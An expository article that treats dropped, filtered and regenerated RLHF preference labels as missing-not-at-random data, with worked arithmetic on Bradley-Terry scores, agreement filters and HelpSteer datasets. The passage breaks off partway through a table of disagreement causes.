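# Dropped and regenerated preference labels as data missing not at random in AI alignment

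## What is dropped from preference data, and what takes its place?

Preference data record which of two responses from a language model somebody judged better. Developers use such data late in training, when a model already produces fluent text, to make its answers more helpful and less harmful. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, and developers fit a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the language model towards responses that score highly under the second model.

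Many comparisons never reach training. Annotators skip some, and dataset builders delete others because annotators disagreed or a model's prediction contradicted the label. Builders sometimes fill the gap with a model-generated label or response. Developers generally treat these steps as quality control. Statisticians would also call the result missing data, which distort an estimate when the missing values differ systematically from the rest.

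### From a comparison to a score

The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, a prompt with two responses. An annotator labels the pair by choosing the better response. In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response names Rayleigh scattering and explains that the atmosphere scatters short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other attributes the colour to how light interacts "with the atmosphere and stuff". The annotator picks the first.

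Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, explain that developers ask for comparisons because qualities such as tone or creativity have no single correct answer, and because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. The resulting label is only relative. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on RLHF, points out that both responses may be wrong and the "chosen" one merely less so. Annotators often also grade how strongly they prefer one response, but developers commonly reduce this grade to a two-way choice before fitting a model.

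The model that developers fit to these labels is the reward model, which gives each response a score. It is usually a language model whose final layer outputs a single number instead of the next word. Nobody tells it what the scores should be. Developers infer them from the choices, with the help of an assumption that dates from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model:

P(response 1 preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(−D))

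Here D is the score of response 1 minus the score of response 2. If the scores are 2.5 and 1.5, then D = 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or about 0.73. Response 1 should win about 73 out of 100 such comparisons.

A probability of 0.73 gives odds of 0.73 to 0.27, or about 2.7 to 1. The natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, which matches D, the difference between the scores. This holds for every value of D, so the Bradley-Terry model assumes that the log-odds of preferring response 1 equal the difference between the scores. Log-odds of zero mean an even split, and negative log-odds favour response 2. The same change in probability shifts the log-odds more near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. A 99 per cent preference has log-odds of about 4.6, and a unanimous preference has no finite log-odds.

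Two features of the model matter for missing data. First, adding 100 to both scores doesn't change the model's predictions, so comparisons can reveal only differences between scores. Second, as Liu, Shi and Sun note, the basic model assumes that all annotators share the same underlying preferences. If two groups want different things, a single D has to represent both.

The model is fitted by maximum likelihood, which chooses the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. Each label carries a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With D = 1, the penalty is 0.31 for a label favoring response 1 and 1.31 for one favoring response 2. A label that goes against the current scores therefore changes them more than one that agrees with them. Some of the filters described below remove the labels that go against the scores.

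After training the reward model, developers have the language model answer many prompts, score the answers, and update it to make high-scoring answers more likely. They add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because this training can lead the language model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Another popular method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), has no separate reward model. It expresses the score difference through the language model's own probabilities and fits the Bradley-Terry formula to the same pairs. If a comparison is missing from the data, neither method trains on it.

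### Where a comparison can be lost

The blue-sky pair can go through a pipeline like the one used for NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets, which Lambert lists as the largest recent releases of human preference data for language models. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had a vendor send each pair to three to five annotators, who worked independently. Each annotator graded the pair from −3 (response 1 is much better) to 3 (response 2 is much better), with no zero, or chose "Neither response is valid".

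The earliest loss occurs when an annotator who feels unable to rate a pair skips it. The annotator might not know the subject, or might see nothing to choose between the answers, and the missing grade looks the same in both cases. Researchers who simulate annotators have to decide what causes a skip. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026), which deals with recorded behaviour instead of text, has its simulated annotators skip a comparison when neither option is informative, as measured by the scores that drive their choices. This rule is an assumption and doesn't show how real annotators behave.

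An annotator may instead declare both responses invalid. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues meant this option for responses so bad that picking a winner is pointless. For the successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) removed a pair if even one annotator chose this option. If one annotator called the blue-sky pair invalid, four usable grades could be lost with it. This rule also removes comparisons between two poor answers, though according to Lambert a model can still learn from them.

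Ties are harder to use, because the usual training loss function needs a winner and a loser. Some interfaces still let annotators record them. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, offered "about the same" as the middle of a five-point scale. Developers can leave ties out or keep them by training with a target split evenly between the two responses, as *To Go Far, Go Together* does. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues offered no tie option, to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice and make them look harder at small differences.

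Averaging still produced ties. Grades of −1, −1 and 1 have a mean of −0.33, which rounds to zero, and reward model training excluded pairs with an overall grade of zero. The stated reason was that a near-zero average indicates low confidence and may add noise. Yet two of the three annotators in this example preferred response 1. A two-to-one preference is an ordinary value under the Bradley-Terry model, with log-odds of about 0.69, and the three votes provide some evidence for it, though not much.

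Suppose, though, that four annotators grade the blue-sky pair −2, −2, −1 and 3. The fourth may have been careless, or may have thought that a technical term explains nothing to a layperson. Either way, the HelpSteer procedure drops the 3, because it keeps only the three grades closest together. Their mean rounds to −2, "Response 1 is better", and the overall label doesn't show that anyone strongly disagreed.

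Both HelpSteer teams exclude the whole pair if the three closest grades still span more than two points. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues give the example of −3, −1, 2 and 3, where the closest three (−1, 2 and 3) span four points. Such a rule, which keeps a pair only if its human annotators agree closely enough, is an agreement filter. *Omni-Reward* (2025) applied another one when building a benchmark for reward models, removing samples on which the annotators reached no consensus. Agreement filters can therefore affect the tests of a reward model as well as its training data.

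Wang, Zeng and colleagues justify the filter by writing that large disagreement suggests either an overly subjective task or annotators who missed something important. The filter cannot distinguish between these cases. An annotator who overlooks a factual error gives a faulty measurement, whereas annotators who disagree about whether a layperson needs the term "Rayleigh scattering" correctly measure a divided population.

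Some labels are dropped because of concerns about the annotator rather than the pair being compared. Wang, Zeng and colleagues filtered out under-performing annotators, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded judgements linked to failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. How a team measures performance affects whose labels are lost. A planted question with a known answer detects inattention and has little to do with taste, whereas filtering out annotators who often disagree with their colleagues would also remove attentive people with unusual preferences. Losses can be larger still when vendors deliver labels in weekly batches, as Lambert describes. He expects buyers to discard a greater share of the early batches because of quality problems.

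A model-agreement filter may then drop more labels. It keeps a pair only if its label matches the prediction of a reward model or of an AI judge, which is a language model asked to say which response is better. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used such checks to sort a very large pool of public preference pairs. They kept a pair unchanged if their current reward model gave its recorded label a probability above one half, and otherwise sent it to AI judges. They had set aside the pairs with original human labels for an earlier stage, so a label that failed the reward model's check generally had not come from a human. They also ran a stricter filter with a "gold" reward model, fitted only to pairs that people had verified. This filter kept a pair only if its label agreed with the gold model and with either the AI judges or the main reward model.

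A softer alternative to dropping a pair is to keep it but give it little weight. *RE-PO* (2025) weights each label by an estimate of how likely it is to be correct. In one of its examples, the prompt requires a single number as the answer. The response labeled as better gives the correct number, then adds a long series of unrelated problems and solutions, many of them wrong. The label received a weight of about 0.04, which is close to deleting it. The low weight looks justified here, and any account of dropped preferences has to allow that some labels are mistakes.

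### Three kinds of replacement

Developers sometimes replace dropped preference data with model-generated data, partly because it costs less. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, Lambert estimates that a human preference label costs from one dollar to more than ten, and an AI label less than a cent. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic published in 2022, was the first documented large-scale use of model-generated data for RLHF. Models now write prompts and responses, label preferences and filter the results, although according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

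The most conservative replacement is a new label from a different judge, with the prompt and both responses unchanged. When a label failed the check in Skywork-Reward-V2, several AI judges compared the two responses again, in random order and with similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Liu, Zeng and colleagues then pooled the answers, first within each model and then across models.

A cheaper option is to flip the old label, so that the rejected response becomes the chosen one. Liu, Zeng and colleagues call this "recycling" and report that it improved their reward models at no extra annotation cost. Flipping makes sense if the discarded label was the reverse of the truth. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models such reversals by assuming that the annotator has a real intention, which follows the Bradley-Terry formula, and that outside factors sometimes reverse it before it enters the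 data. Its method estimates the chance of a reversal for each pair and adjusts the training penalty accordingly. If the fourth annotator of the blue-sky pair clicked the wrong button, a flip restores the intended vote, but if that annotator really preferred the plainer answer, it turns a dissenting vote into another vote for the majority. For a true tie, neither label is correct.

The most drastic replacement is a new pair. Developers have a model write several fresh responses to the prompt, score them all with a reward model, and take the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. *DCRM* (2025), which proposes a different way of picking the two, describes this as the conventional method. For the blue-sky prompt, it might produce an excellent explanation and a hopeless one, and the label on that pair may well be right. But the annotators had disagreed about whether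 a technical explanation beats a casual one, and the dataset no longer contains that comparison or their answers to it.

Survey researchers call this problem substitution, where the organisers interview another household when the selected one does not reply. *Time trends in the use of field-substitution* (Demarest, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2022) describes how this works in the Belgian Health Interview Survey. The organisers select three alternatives for each household, similar in neighbourhood, household size and the age of the main contact. Interviewers must make at least five attempts before they can class a household as unreachable. If a household is unreachable or refuses, the central office invites the next one on the list.

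The standard objection, as Harter, McMichael and Deng (2022) summarise it in *New Approach for Handling Drop Point Addresses in Mail/Web Surveys*, is that substitute households have by definition replied, so they may resemble the original respondents rather than the people who failed to respond, and the bias remains or even grows. The European Social Survey forbids substitution. Demarest and colleagues reply that critics mostly have loose versions in mind, where interviewers give up early and choose the replacements themselves. Nishimura (2015), in *Substitution of Nonresponding Units in Probability Sampling*, finds no conclusive evidence that substitution does worse than the usual alternatives, such as weighting. But he quotes the statisticians Roderick Little and Donald Rubin, who advise analysts to treat a substitute's answers as imputed values, meaning informed guesses about the missing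 ones.

That advice seems to apply even more strongly to generated preference pairs. A new pair has the same prompt as the lost one, which is a closer match than neighbourhood and household size. But the conventional method selects the new pair for the widest gap in scores, whereas the original may be missing because people found the choice close. A reward model also decides which response is preferred, while a substitute household gives its own answers.

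These losses don't necessarily do much damage. If a server fault wiped out a random tenth of the labels, the rest would still give a fair, if slightly less precise, picture of what the annotators preferred. Statisticians classify missing data by whether the chance of a value being lost depends on nothing in the data, on things still on record, or on the lost value itself. The damage to preference data depends on which of these applies, and so on whether the lost preferences are like the kept ones.

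## When does being dropped depend on the preference itself?

Rubin observed in *Missing at Random* (1973) that most articles on missing values assumed the losses were random and ignored their cause. In *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), he worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the cause. He treated whether a value is kept or lost as a random variable whose distribution may depend on the data.

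### The conditions for a single comparison

Let z be the prompt, the two responses, and any other recorded information about them, such as the topic. Let the label Y be 1 for a vote for response 1 and 0 for a vote for response 2. The retention indicator R is 1 if the label is kept in the data and 0 if it is dropped. Rubin's scheme classifies missing data by P(R = 1 | Y, z), the probability that a label is kept given its value and z.

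Labels are missing completely at random (MCAR) if this probability is one fixed number:

P(R = 1 | Y, z) = c

The server fault destroys a random tenth of the labels, so c = 0.9. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains that the causes of such losses are unrelated to the data.

Labels are missing at random (MAR) if the probability may vary, but only with what is on record:

P(R = 1 | Y, z) = P(R = 1 | z)

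Preference labels are "missing at random" if, given the recorded features, whether a label is missing doesn't depend on the preference itself. The name is misleading, because a developer could discard four in five comparisons about poetry and still satisfy this condition. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026) state it for human judgements of AI outputs in *Labels or Preferences?*. With a limited budget, they choose which items to send to people based on each item and the two models' outputs for it. The choice uses only recorded features and comes before anyone votes, so it can't depend on the vote.

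Labels are missing not at random (MNAR) if, for at least some z,

P(R = 1 | Y = 1, z) ≠ P(R = 1 | Y = 0, z)

A model-agreement filter is an extreme case. If the filtering model predicts that response 1 wins, the filter keeps every label of 1 and drops every label of 0.

Suppose that 100 annotators compare the two blue-sky answers and 70 prefer the technical one. If a fault deletes half the votes at random, about 35 votes for the technical answer and 15 for the other remain, so the technical answer still has about 70 per cent support. If a filter instead removes a tenth of the majority's votes and half of the minority's, 63 and 15 remain, and the technical answer appears to have 81 per cent support.

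Being dropped can depend on the preference without being caused by it. Suppose that half the annotators have studied physics. They never skip the blue-sky pair, and 90 per cent of them prefer the technical answer. The other half skip it half the time and would split evenly if they all voted. Nobody skips because of a preference, but the people who skip are also more likely to favour the plain answer, so 82 per cent of the potential votes for the technical answer reach the dataset, against 58 per cent of those for the plain one. The losses are MNAR unless the dataset records who has studied physics, in which case they are MAR.

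According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), the datasets available for analysis typically contain prompts, responses and labels, and often timestamps. They don't reliably identify the annotators, and they usually lack any record of workload, breaks or earlier tasks. The paper's untested hypothesis is that stressful work shifts what annotators prefer. If stress also made them skip more often, the missing labels would be MNAR in any analysis without a record of working conditions.

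### When can a developer ignore the dropping process?

Developers who fit a reward model to whatever labels remain are ignoring the dropping process. To see when that is harmless, write θ for the reward model's parameters and φ for those of the dropping process, such as the rate at which annotators skip difficult subjects. A kept label contributes this to the likelihood:

P(Y | z; θ) × P(R = 1 | Y, z; φ)

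A dropped label could have had either value, so its contribution adds up the two possibilities:

P(Y = 1 | z; θ) × P(R = 0 | Y = 1, z; φ) + P(Y = 0 | z; θ) × P(R = 0 | Y = 0, z; φ)

Under MAR the two dropping probabilities are equal, so they can come outside the sum. The probabilities of the two labels then add up to 1, and θ disappears. The likelihood for the whole dataset therefore splits into one part that contains only θ and another that contains only φ. Developers maximise the first part when they fit the kept labels. Rubin calls a dropping process "ignorable" when an analyst can leave it out in this way.

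Ignorable losses still reduce precision somewhat. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) warn in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that practitioners may take the word “ignorable” to mean they can forget that any data are missing.

Rubin's second condition is that θ and φ be distinct, meaning that any value of one could go with any value of the other. The simulated annotators in *To Go Far, Go Together* violate it because the scores that drive their choices also determine when they skip. If those scores depend only on recorded data, the skips are still MAR, but they contain information about the scores that an analyst loses by ignoring the skips. By the reasoning of Seaman and colleagues, the analyst's estimates are still valid if the true process is MAR, so a failure of distinctness is much less serious than a failure of MAR.

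Statisticians have also used "missing at random" (MAR) in more than one sense. Rubin's 1976 definition concerns only the losses that actually occurred. Given the values still on record, the probability of those exact losses must be the same whatever the missing values were. Seaman and colleagues call this realised MAR. Most later authors, some citing Rubin, required this for every dataset and pattern of losses that could have arisen, which Seaman and colleagues call everywhere MAR. Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, similarly distinguish data that are missing at random from a mechanism that is "missing always at random".

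The statisticians Heitjan and Diggle disagreed in print over whether a dataset with nothing missing is missing at random (MAR), and the same question arises for filters. Suppose a model-agreement filter runs on a batch in which every label happens to match the prediction, so it drops none. Heitjan would call the batch MAR because there are no missing values for the losses to depend on. Diggle would not, because the filter would have removed a contrary label. Heitjan was using the definition called realised MAR, and Diggle the one called everywhere MAR. Realised MAR is enough for drawing likelihood or Bayesian conclusions from this one batch. A developer who runs the same filter on many batches and wants to know whether it will bias the scores on average needs everywhere MAR.

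When comparisons are independent of one another, everywhere MAR reduces to the one-line condition given earlier. Agreement filters break that independence because they keep or drop an annotator's label according to how other annotators voted. For instance, the HelpSteer procedure keeps the three closest grades, so it drops the 3 from −2, −2, −1 and 3. If the fourth grade had been −2, the procedure would have kept it and dropped the −1. The chance of losing the fourth grade therefore depends on its value even when the other three grades are the same, so the loss is MNAR for anyone who sees only those three.

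*Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) criticises Rubin's definition as opaque and instead classifies missingness by the relations between variables. This is practical for preference data because a builder can list the variables that drive each filter and check which are still on record. The builder has to rely on knowledge of the pipeline because, for any MNAR model of the kept data, some MAR model fits equally well.

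### Which preference is missing?

So far Y has been one annotator's vote, but the target preference, the quantity that complete data would measure, may be something else. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset for which 3,603 people in five countries compared responses, under instructions to rely solely on their own opinions instead of an external rubric. The natural target here is the votes themselves, or the share of each population that prefers a given response. A team that supplies a rubric presumably wants the verdict of a careful reader who applies it, and will treat more of the disagreement as error.

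Suppose that a builder collects three votes on each pair and keeps only unanimous pairs. If 70 per cent of a population prefer response 1, a vote for response 1 survives when both other annotators agree with it, which happens 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). A vote for response 2 survives only 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the votes are MNAR. The population shares are also MNAR, because a pair's chance of surviving depends on how the population is divided. That chance is 37 per cent here (0.7³ + 0.3³), but it would be 73 per cent if 90 per cent preferred response 1, and 25 per cent if the population were evenly divided.

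Votes can also be MAR when shares are MNAR. Suppose annotators skip every pair on which the population is evenly divided, the builder randomises which response comes first, and an analyst knows only each pair's topic. A vote for response 1 is then no more likely to be missing than a vote for response 2, so the votes are MAR. The shares are MNAR because the missing ones are those near one half. The full text of a pair fixes its share in a given population, but each pair usually occurs only once, so analysts have to group pairs by features such as topic or length. Pairs that look alike on those features can divide people very differently.

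A third possible target is the judgement an annotator would reach on reflection. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0 per cent of 75 comparisons. This rate was 73.9 per cent when they had first called one response much better and 58.6 per cent when they had called it slightly better. The team then tested models on only the "much better" pairs.

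A repeat rate of 68 per cent could arise if each answer independently matched a stable judgement four times in five, because 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If this is right, and 90 per cent of annotators would choose response 1 on reflection, a builder who keeps a first vote only when the annotator repeats it will keep 78 per cent of first votes for response 1 but only 38 per cent of those for response 2. The votes are therefore MNAR, but the considered judgements are MCAR, because annotators who favour response 2 on reflection repeat their answers just as often as those who favour response 1.

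This filter even helps, raising Response 1's share of the votes from 74 per cent to 85 per cent, closer to the true 90. That is a good argument for quality control, but it assumes that slips are equally common on both sides and that annotators have a stable judgement. If preferences vary with the annotator's state, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, the labels average over whichever states were common while people were working.

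### Was there a preference to lose?

A skip hides a preference only if the annotator had one. Kroh (2006), in *Taking Don't Knows as Valid Responses*, argues that "don't know" can be a valid answer to a survey question, with no true value behind it. Analysts who fill in a value are then estimating what the respondent would have said if the question had applied. An annotator who skips because they can't tell two accounts of Rayleigh scattering apart may have no preference between them. Some annotators who do vote may not have one either, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reports that people mostly failed to notice when an experimenter swapped their choices.

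Whether a skipped comparison counts as missing data can depend on how the data will be used. Before Slovenia's 1990 independence plebiscite, some people told a public opinion survey that they didn't know how they would vote. The plebiscite counted anyone who stayed away as a "no", so each of these people would count as a "yes" or a "no", and the survey was missing that value. Preference data have no such rule. A developer who wants to know how people choose when they have to may treat a skip as a missing vote. If the aim is to learn whether people care about the difference between two responses, "no preference" is a third answer, and a recorded skip is not missing data.

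Silence from chatbot users is harder to interpret. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) studies preferences that developers infer from user actions, such as copying a response. A satisfied user may not copy the response, and some responses are more likely than others to prompt any action. The user may well have a preference despite not acting on it, and treating silence as dislike would be a mistake. If satisfied users react more often than dissatisfied ones to otherwise similar responses, the missing labels are MNAR even for the company that holds every log.

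### Who holds the records?

The same filter can create different missing-data problems for the curator who builds a dataset and the user who downloads it. Blocker and Meng (2013), in *The potential and perils of preprocessing*, study the general case, in which a "preprocessor" condenses raw data and a "downstream analyst" works from the result. They call the outcome "engineered missingness" because somebody chose what to leave out. One of their examples is NASA's satellite readings, which go through numbered levels of processing. By Level 2, the raw readings usually can't be reconstructed.

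Take the unanimity filter again, with the population share as the target. The curator holds all three votes on every pair, and the filter uses nothing else. Given the votes, the share has no further influence on which pairs go:

P(R = 1 | share, votes, z) = P(R = 1 | votes, z)

The losses are therefore MAR for the curator, even if the curator doesn't know the share. A handful of votes would not reveal it anyway. The MultiPref dataset, which *Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyses, has four votes on each pair. Four votes from a population that favours response 1 by 70 to 30 would split two to two about 26 per cent of the time.

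A user of the filtered release has no votes for the dropped pairs. Among pairs that look alike in the remaining data, those that people disagree on were more likely to be dropped, so the same missing labels are MNAR for the user. They also become MNAR for the curator if the curator deletes the raw votes after filtering.

Publishing individual votes gives users more of the records that the curator had. The HelpSteer3 release, as NVIDIA describes it, has 40,476 preference samples with individual preferences from up to three annotators, each with a reason of one or two sentences. Users can see some of the disagreement behind an overall label, but not the grades that the filter removed or the pairs that it excluded. *A SMART Mnemonic Sounds like "Glue Tonic"* (2024), a study of memory aids for vocabulary, filtered out items with fewer than two annotations. Its team promised to release the full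 set of preferences as well as the filtered one, which would give users the same records as the curator for that filter.

There is a case for releasing processed data as well. Blocker and Meng accept that raw data give later analysts the most freedom, but note that most users find them too complicated to use. The people who collected the data also tend to understand its measurement errors better than later users do. These are reasons to have curators design the filter, but they don't justify destroying the data it removes.

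### Losing the label or the whole pair

If a builder deletes only the label, the dataset still contains the prompt and both responses. A user can count the missing labels, check whether they cluster in certain topics, and ask new people to supply them. Sometimes the user can also work out the original label. A model-agreement filter deletes labels that disagree with a model's prediction. Suppose this filter caused all the missing labels and the user has the model. Where the model predicts response 1, the missing label must have favored response 2. The user can therefore recover every label, even though the losses are as strongly MNAR as possible.

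If the builder deletes the whole pair, no blank label marks the loss, and the user may not know how many pairs the filter removed. Statisticians call such a sample truncated. Under MAR, the remaining labels still fairly represent how people vote on pairs like those that remain. But the user can't estimate P(R = 1 | z) from the release alone, and so can't tell which kinds of prompt have become rarer or reweight the remaining pairs to compensate. Replacing the deleted pair with a generated one makes the loss even harder to notice, because the dataset doesn't shrink.

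If the target is the population share and the curator keeps every raw vote, the main ways a comparison goes missing from the data can be classified as follows.

| How the comparison disappears | Curator with all raw votes | User of the filtered release | Assumption behind the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A server fault wipes out labels | MCAR | MCAR | The fault strikes regardless of topic, annotator or vote |
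| The builder sends only some pairs for labelling | MAR | MAR if the release includes the features used, otherwise possibly MNAR | The choice uses only recorded features and precedes any vote |
| An annotator skips an unfamiliar subject | MAR if the records cover expertise, otherwise MNAR | Usually MNAR | Experts and novices prefer different responses, and expertise fully explains the link between skipping and preference |
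| An annotator skips for lack of any preference | Nothing missing | MNAR if the release leaves out skips | "No preference" counts as an answer |
| The builder drops the most distant grade | MAR | MNAR | The rule uses only the recorded grades |
| An agreement filter, or an average near zero, removes the pair | MAR | MNAR | Pairs that look alike on the remaining record divide people to different degrees |
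| One "neither response is valid" removes the pair | MAR | MNAR | Pairs that attract this verdict differ in share from others that look alike |
| A model-agreement filter removes the pair | MAR | MNAR | The curator stores the rejected label, and people sometimes disagree with the model |
| The builder removes annotators who fail a planted question | MAR | Close to MCAR | Careless annotators would vote like the rest if they paid attention |
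| The builder removes annotators who often disagree with colleagues | MAR | MNAR | Their unusual votes reflect real preferences |
| A chatbot user gives no feedback | MNAR | MNAR | Satisfied and dissatisfied users react at different rates to similar responses |

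## Which comparisons do real preference datasets drop?

A filter's harm depends on how many pairs it removes and how those pairs differ from the rest. Dataset builders often publish the number but rarely the pairs, so there is much less evidence about how the removed pairs differ. NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference is a good first case because Wang, Bukharin and colleagues describe each step and give enough figures to check the total.

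### How HelpSteer2-Preference lost 30 per cent of its pairs

The HelpSteer scale runs from −3 to 3 with no zero, so annotators couldn't record a tie. The guidelines told annotators who found two responses equally good to prefer the shorter one. A tie could therefore be recorded as a slight preference for the shorter response, and the grade alone doesn't distinguish it from a real preference. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues examined the 7.6 per cent of written justifications that never stated which response was better, and found that some annotators had described the two as equal.

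The builders dropped 10 per cent of pairs because the three closest grades spanned more than two points, then 22 per cent of the remaining pairs because the average rounded to zero. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report 9,125 pairs in the dataset, including those with zero preference, and the earlier paper reports 7,118 without them. The difference, 2,007, is 22 per cent of 9,125. If 9,125 is 90 per cent of the original total, the builders started with about 10,140 pairs and dropped about 3,020 of them, or 30 per cent.

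Together, the two rules keep a pair only if its three closest grades all favour the same response. Three grades on the same side of zero can't span more than two points, and their average can't round to zero, so neither rule removes them. If the grades fall on both sides of zero and span more than two points, the first rule removes the pair. If they span two points or fewer, every grade must be −1 or 1, so the average is a third of a point above or below zero. That rounds to zero, and the second rule removes the pair.

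The spread rule's strictness depends on the number of annotators. With three usable grades, all three people must prefer the same response for the pair to stay. With five, at least three grades always fall on the same side of zero, so the rule can't remove the pair. For example, grades of −3, −3, −3, 3 and 3 produce an overall grade of −3, "Response 1 is much better", although two of the five people preferred Response 2 just as strongly. The pair stays in the dataset with a label that doesn't show their disagreement.

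The zero-preference pairs are milder cases. If such a pair has three grades, they must be two slight preferences for one response and one for the other. Many of these pairs may be close to real ties, but the annotators' separate helpfulness ratings for each response suggest that some are not. About a third of the zero-preference pairs (7.4 per cent of the 9,125 pairs) had helpfulness scores that differed by at least a point. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues attribute this to disagreements that cancelled out in the average.

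### Why agreement rises after filtering

The case for these rules rests partly on a statistic called weighted kappa, which measures how closely annotators agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = 1 − (average squared gap between two annotators' grades) / (average squared gap expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The formula squares the gap between ratings, so a disagreement three times as wide counts nine times as much.

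In HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489 for the raw grades. It rose to 0.843 after the builders kept the three closest grades and applied the spread rule, and to 0.878 after they removed the zero-preference pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues rightly conclude that removing outlying grades improves agreement, but a rule that selects pairs for agreement will raise it whether or not the labels get better.

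If three annotators ignore the responses and flip coins, all three will favour response 1 an eighth of the time and response 2 another eighth, so a unanimity rule keeps 25 per cent of the pairs. The annotators agree on every pair that remains, so kappa rises from 0 to 1, but the labels still carry no information about which response is better.

The same thing happens on the HelpSteer scale. If three annotators each pick one of the six grades at random, there are 216 equally likely combinations. Of these, 60 pass the spread rule, and 54 of those also have a nonzero average, which is again 25 per cent of all combinations. The table compares the kappa values that this random grading would produce with the real ones.

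| Stage | Pairs in HelpSteer2-Preference | Reported kappa | Share kept with three random graders | Kappa with three random graders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw grades | About 10,140 | 0.489 | 100% | 0 |
| After the spread rule | 9,125 | 0.843 | 28% | 0.83 |
| After removing zero preferences | 7,118 | 0.878 | 25% | 0.86 |

The last column measures gaps on the numerical scale. If we instead count the steps between neighbouring options, so that −1 and 1 are one step apart, the values are 0.76 and 0.77. On either measure, people who never read the responses could get most of the way to 0.878.

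The real annotators clearly did read them. Their raw kappa of 0.489 is far above chance, and they lost 30 per cent of their pairs, whereas three random graders would have lost 75 per cent. Those two figures are the useful evidence of grading quality, and the final kappa adds little.

Filtering can also make labels much more accurate. Suppose that every pair has a correct answer and that each annotator independently finds it 80 per cent of the time. A majority vote of three is then right 90 per cent of the time. A unanimity rule keeps 52 per cent of the pairs, and 98 per cent of their labels are right. But if the pairs are matters of taste on which the population is evenly divided, honest votes are distributed like coin flips. The unanimity rule then keeps a quarter of the pairs, and half the population would reject the label on each one.

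Kappa after filtering is 1 in all of these cases, so a builder can't use it to determine which one applies. It would help to have the surviving pairs judged by a fourth annotator whose vote played no part in the filtering. That annotator would agree with the label about 79 per cent of the time in the example with correct answers, but 50 per cent of the time with coin flips or an evenly divided population.

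### What later datasets keep and discard

HelpSteer3-Preference applies nearly the same rules to a larger dataset. Wang, Zeng and colleagues release the zero-preference pairs but leave them out when training reward models. This is an improvement for users, who can study those pairs or put them back. But because of the arithmetic of the rating scale, these pairs contain only slight preferences. The researchers had already removed pairs whose closest three grades conflicted more strongly. The disagreements visible in the overall labels are therefore the mildest ones, and may be a poor guide to the rest.

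The paper reports a kappa of 0.890 for the new dataset, compared with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference. It lists HelpSteer2-Preference at 9,125 pairs, but the original HelpSteer2-Preference paper reports a kappa of 0.843 for that set, and 0.878 only for the 7,118 pairs without zero preferences.

The same rule can also remove a larger share of one part of a dataset than of another. In the general, science and coding parts of HelpSteer3-Preference, overall grades cluster around −2 and 2. In the multilingual part they cluster around zero, so leaving out zeros should remove more of that part. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the multilingual annotators, who came from a different vendor, may have learned to give more hedged grades, or that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, with smaller differences between the responses. If the vendor is the reason, the reward model is trained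 on fewer multilingual comparisons because of how annotators were taught to use the scale.

*Omni-Reward* removed a similar share of its data, mostly for a different reason. Its benchmark tests reward models on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Each pair of responses comes with a written criterion, such as a particular user's taste, and three doctoral students in computer science judged which response met it better. The team discarded 23 per cent of samples because the criterion was invalid, then 15 per cent because the judgements conflicted. The total is 38 per cent if both figures are shares of the original samples, or about 35 per cent if the second is a share of the samples that remained after the first step.

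Only the 15 per cent reflects disagreement, but that is surprisingly high for annotators who had similar training, could call a tie, and were given a written standard of judgement. A more varied group with a vaguer instruction would probably have disagreed more.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* comes closest to examining dropped pairs directly. It uses the individual annotations behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including HelpSteer2 pairs that the public version leaves out because of high disagreement. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, and its annotators could declare a tie. The HelpSteer2 data have about 12,000 pairs, with separate helpfulness ratings for each response, and the paper treats a higher rating for one response as a preference for it.

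The team called a pair "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every annotator recorded only a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39 per cent of pairs diverged, as did 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11 per cent of all MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of all HelpSteer2 pairs. The definition leaves out the mild disagreements that make up HelpSteer2-Preference's zero-preference pairs, so the findings apply mainly to more serious disagreements.

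To find out why people disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Which reading of an unclear prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
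| Format | Whether to use lists, headings or paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
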